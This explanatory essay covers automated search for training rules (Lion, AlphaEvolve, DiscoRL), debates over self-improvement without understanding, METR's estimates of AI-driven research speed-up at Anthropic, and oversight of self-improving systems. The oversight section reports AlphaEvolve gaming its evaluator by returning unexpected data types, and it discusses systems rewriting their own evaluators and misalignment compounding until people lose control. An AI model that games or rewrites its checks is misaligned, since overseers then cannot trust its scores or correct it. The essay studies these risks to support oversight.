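One of the searches for Lion used 100 chips for three days, or 300 chip-days. Its proxy tasks could be 10,000 times smaller than the training runs that people cared about. If Chen and colleagues had tested the same candidates at full size, one search would have taken about 3 million chip-days, a thousand times the compute of their whole project. The search was feasible only because the tasks were small, and they then needed a series of larger tasks to filter out rules that worked well only on small ones.

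Understanding reduces the number of experiments needed to find an improvement. Loshchilov and Hutter saw that Adam wrongly rescaled the weight decay along with the gradient, so they only needed experiments to confirm one change instead of running thousands to find it. Searches by language models similarly needed a few hundred candidates or fewer, because the models had been trained on text about such changes.

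Search therefore slows down as models grow, because each test takes more compute. Small tests avoid this, but the search then relies on them to predict what happens at full size. When they don't, somebody has to find out what changes with size. In AutoML-Zero, the length of a vector changed, and people discovered this by reading the code.

### Does a language model search without understanding?

Understanding-free improvement means improving a system by testing changes, without an explanation of why they work. Random search over programs fits this description well once people have set it up. LLM-guided search is a less clear case, with good arguments on both sides.

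The case against is that a language model relies on existing knowledge to propose changes. It replaces Adam with AdamW because it has read that the change tends to help and why. This knowledge measurably affects the results. The agents of Chen, Wen and Kirchner reduced sycophancy more when they had a survey of published research. In the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, o3-mini did well on an optimizer with familiar inputs but failed on a memoryless rule with 20 unusual inputs. If understanding played no part, it would be hard to explain why the model's success depended so much on what people had already written. On this view, an LLM-guided search mostly uses understanding that human researchers built up earlier.

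One argument that AI can improve itself without understanding is that the search selects programs by their scores. AlphaEvolve runs an evaluator on each program and stores the result, and the model's explanation doesn't affect the score. If an edit is useful, it is kept along with its explanation, even when the explanation is wrong, like the mistaken comment about noise in AlphaEvolve's optimizer for matrix multiplication. Similarly, DiscoPOP's loss function rises before it falls, and no one had to justify that shape before using it.

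The answer depends on the step of the cycle, because proposing changes draws on understanding but selecting among them does not. It is still uncertain how much the proposals depend on understanding, because Google DeepMind's tests of AlphaEvolve never replaced the language model's edits with random ones.

A model may also understand an improvement that people don't. If a model has a correct reason for an edit, the edit works, and no person reads the reason, then people have improved a system without understanding it, but the improvement still depended on an explanation. Step 2 of the complexity brake could therefore still be true. Step 3 would then have to apply to machines, and the brake would hold only if explanations got harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them.

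### Lehman's objection to endless small steps

Joel Lehman, an AI researcher at Lila Sciences and the University of Oxford, wrote a commentary on DiscoRL that *Nature* published in 2025. He called the work an impressive step but didn't think it had brought us to the verge of AI that improves itself without human guidance.

Lehman's main reason concerns the search space, the set of all rules that a search could find. The space has to be broad enough to contain new ideas, but restricted and smooth enough to search. These requirements conflict. A search over a single learning rate is easy but can't discover momentum. The space of all short programs contains momentum, but even on a simplified version of linear regression, only about one program in ten million was any good. According to Lehman, DiscoRL's main conceptual advance was a space that meets both requirements better than earlier ones,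 and people designed that space.

DiscoRL's meta-network can choose any target for an agent's policy and predictions, but it can't add a new step to the agent's decision-making. The search therefore couldn't find an algorithm like MuZero, which plans before it acts. Lehman argues that widening the search space to include really different ideas takes new human insight.

The search doesn't address some problems, such as how to choose the reward. DiscoRL takes the reward as given, but in real applications people often don't know how to write a good one. Lehman's example is sycophancy, since users give good feedback to a language model that flatters them. A better update rule won't fix that and might even teach the model to flatter sooner.

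Lehman also doubts that meta-gradients will lead to boundless innovation, because they improve a rule through one long sequence of small adjustments, each justified by measured results.

I find the argument about the space stronger than the argument about small steps.

Small steps can add up to large improvements, as when gradient descent turns random weights into a working language model. Lion's sign operation could also arise from small edits, some of which do nothing until a later edit uses them. Small steps fail when every path to a better rule passes through worse ones, and how often that happens depends on the search space.

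Searches tend to slow down. The searches for Lion levelled off until the team restarted them from the best program so far. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, most graphs of AlphaEvolve's best score rise quickly and then flatten. The search may be running out of easy improvements, or it may be approaching the best possible answer to a mathematical problem. The flattening shows diminishing returns on a fixed problem, but researchers can also change the problem they work on.

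Oh and colleagues drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same DiscoRL experiments. They found that discovery improved with more compute and more varied environments, and they expect that machines may soon discover the reinforcement-learning algorithms that advanced AI requires, instead of people designing them. If they are right, a lab could get better rules by spending more on the search, much as labs have built better language models by spending more on training.

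Lehman accepts that the results improved with scale, so the disagreement is about how much more scale can improve them. Disco57 and Disco103 came from the same kind of search space, so comparing them can't show whether scale makes up for a space that is too narrow. LPG and DiscoRL had different spaces, but DiscoRL also had a longer window, richer environments and much more compute, so its better results are consistent with both views.

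Lehman thinks language models that write code might explore more like a community of human researchers, and says most of the field currently favours this approach. These models aren't limited to a fixed search space, since they can write almost any program. In practice, they have mostly refined known methods, and in Epoch AI's test they didn't come close to a recent human idea that they hadn't seen.

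### How a one per cent gain adds up

AI improves itself only if the system that gets better also does the improving. Most of these searches don't meet that condition. DiscoRL's discovered rule trains agents to play games, but the outer loop that searches for the rule uses a hand-designed algorithm and Adam. Lion trains models but wasn't used in the search that found it. AlphaEvolve comes closest, because it runs on Gemini models and found a faster kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

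Whether such a gain matters depends on what follows it. If every round cuts training time by another 1%, the time left after $n$ rounds is $0.99^n$ of the original, and

$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

so 69 rounds halve it. If each cut is only half as large as the one before, the cuts are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. They add up to less than

$$1\% + 0.5\% + 0.25\% + \dots = 2\%$$

and no number of rounds will save more than that.

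| Rounds | Time saved with equal cuts | Time saved with halving cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 69 | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2.0% |

Both sequences begin with the same 1%, so AlphaEvolve's result fits either. Further work on that kernel can't sustain the first sequence for long, because the kernel probably took only about 5% of training time to begin with. Later savings would have to come from other parts of the system.

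Shorter training might also make the rounds shorter. If each round takes exactly as long as one training run and cuts training time by 1%, the first 69 rounds take as long as 50 of the original ones. If half of the original round time goes to something that doesn't get faster, such as people checking the result, the 69 rounds take as long as about 60. This feedback is mild, at least until training has become several times faster.

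A faster kernel also does not make the model better at research. To get a model that is better at research, the lab has to use the saved time for something else, such as training a larger model.

### Returns to software research

The same question arises for all the software that goes into AI, including update rules. Let $r$ be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research and that software twice as good makes research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

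$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before.

| $r$ | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 |

With $r=0.5$, each doubling needs four times as much accumulated research as the last, but the research goes only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. With $r=2$, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, which takes 0.71 times as long at double speed. The complexity brake amounts to a claim that $r$ is below 1 or soon will be. If $r$ stayed above 1, progress would keep accelerating until it reached some other limit, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

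The best direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, it examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with much uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

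If we take the figure of 80% of the speed-up literally, progress was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast with AI, depending on how we divide the credit. Most of this gain came from AI helping researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

These figures measure how fast progress was in late 2026, but $r$ depends on what happens next. For example, if each generation of models speeds up research by 10% but each new generation takes 15% more research than the last, the generations arrive further and further apart. If each takes only 5% more, they arrive closer together. METR could observe the same speed-up today in either case.

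Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What it means for Claude to lead

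In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic distinguishes AI that collaborates with people from AI that "leads" by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. The company also tracks how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

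A share of the work is different from a gain in speed. Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none, while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then be

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. That lies near the bottom of METR's range. The central estimate is higher, perhaps because Claude also speeds up the work that people still lead.

Bottlenecks can limit the benefit of even large gains in coding speed. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other things, and every result needs both, then infinitely fast coding can only double their output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this kind of model to Anthropic, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The limit matters because Claude's share of coding has grown so much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than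 80% of newly merged code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate than writing code, but models have improved at it too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

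All this is evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, but weak evidence that it can do so without understanding. An agent that leads a research project reads papers, forms hypotheses and interprets experiments. It is much more like a human researcher than like the random edits that produced Lion. Anthropic's figures also give no indication that newly discovered update rules account for the gains.

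### Checking a system that improves itself

If a system begins to replace its own training algorithm, the people checking it will want to know whether each new rule is safe to use. A readable rule makes parts of that job easier. They can see which inputs it uses, look for expressions that will fail on a larger model, and sometimes prove a limit that holds in every training run, as with the bound on Lion's weights. If the rule is stored as network weights, they mostly have to run tests.

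Tests are a weaker check on rules with a long memory. Luo's memory transplants showed that Disco103 can treat two identical agents differently, depending on what its memory holds from earlier in training. Someone who tests such a rule only in short or ordinary runs may therefore miss how it behaves after an unusual history, which isn't a risk with a formula that has no memory.

Yet people learn little about a model by reading the rule that trained it. AdamW fits in three lines, and people have followed its arithmetic for years, but they still can't predict what a large language model trained with it will do in a new situation. Most of what such a model learns comes from the data and the rewards. Even if a self-improving system always wrote its update rules as short formulas, the people checking it would still have to examine every new model.

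Reading the evaluator may be more useful than reading the rule. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score without solving the problem, such as by returning an unexpected type of data that tricked the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, and the team added a trial run and a second agent that checks for known tricks before a long search begins. A system that could rewrite its own evaluator could raise its score more easily that way than by getting better. People therefore need to understand the evaluator and prevent the system from changing it, even if they let the system find rules that nobody can explain.

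Readable code helps only if somebody reads it. One AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The Next Web reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could remove the bottleneck by reviewing less or by having models review the code, but then people would know less about what had changed.

So the complexity brake may still limit oversight even if it doesn't limit search. A search can keep an improvement as soon as the score rises, but people have to investigate to find out what else changed. If improvements arrive faster than people can investigate them, the part of the system that nobody understands keeps growing. Anthropic warns of a similar danger in a passage that The Decoder quotes. If AI fully took over its own improvement, the company says, occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more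 common and harder to explain until people lost control.

Warning thresholds are one safeguard, but it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

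Another proposal is to slow progress deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A lab would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight, but points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A better reinforcement-learning rule, like those DiscoRL searches for, could therefore make a model much more capable without bringing it closer to the limit.
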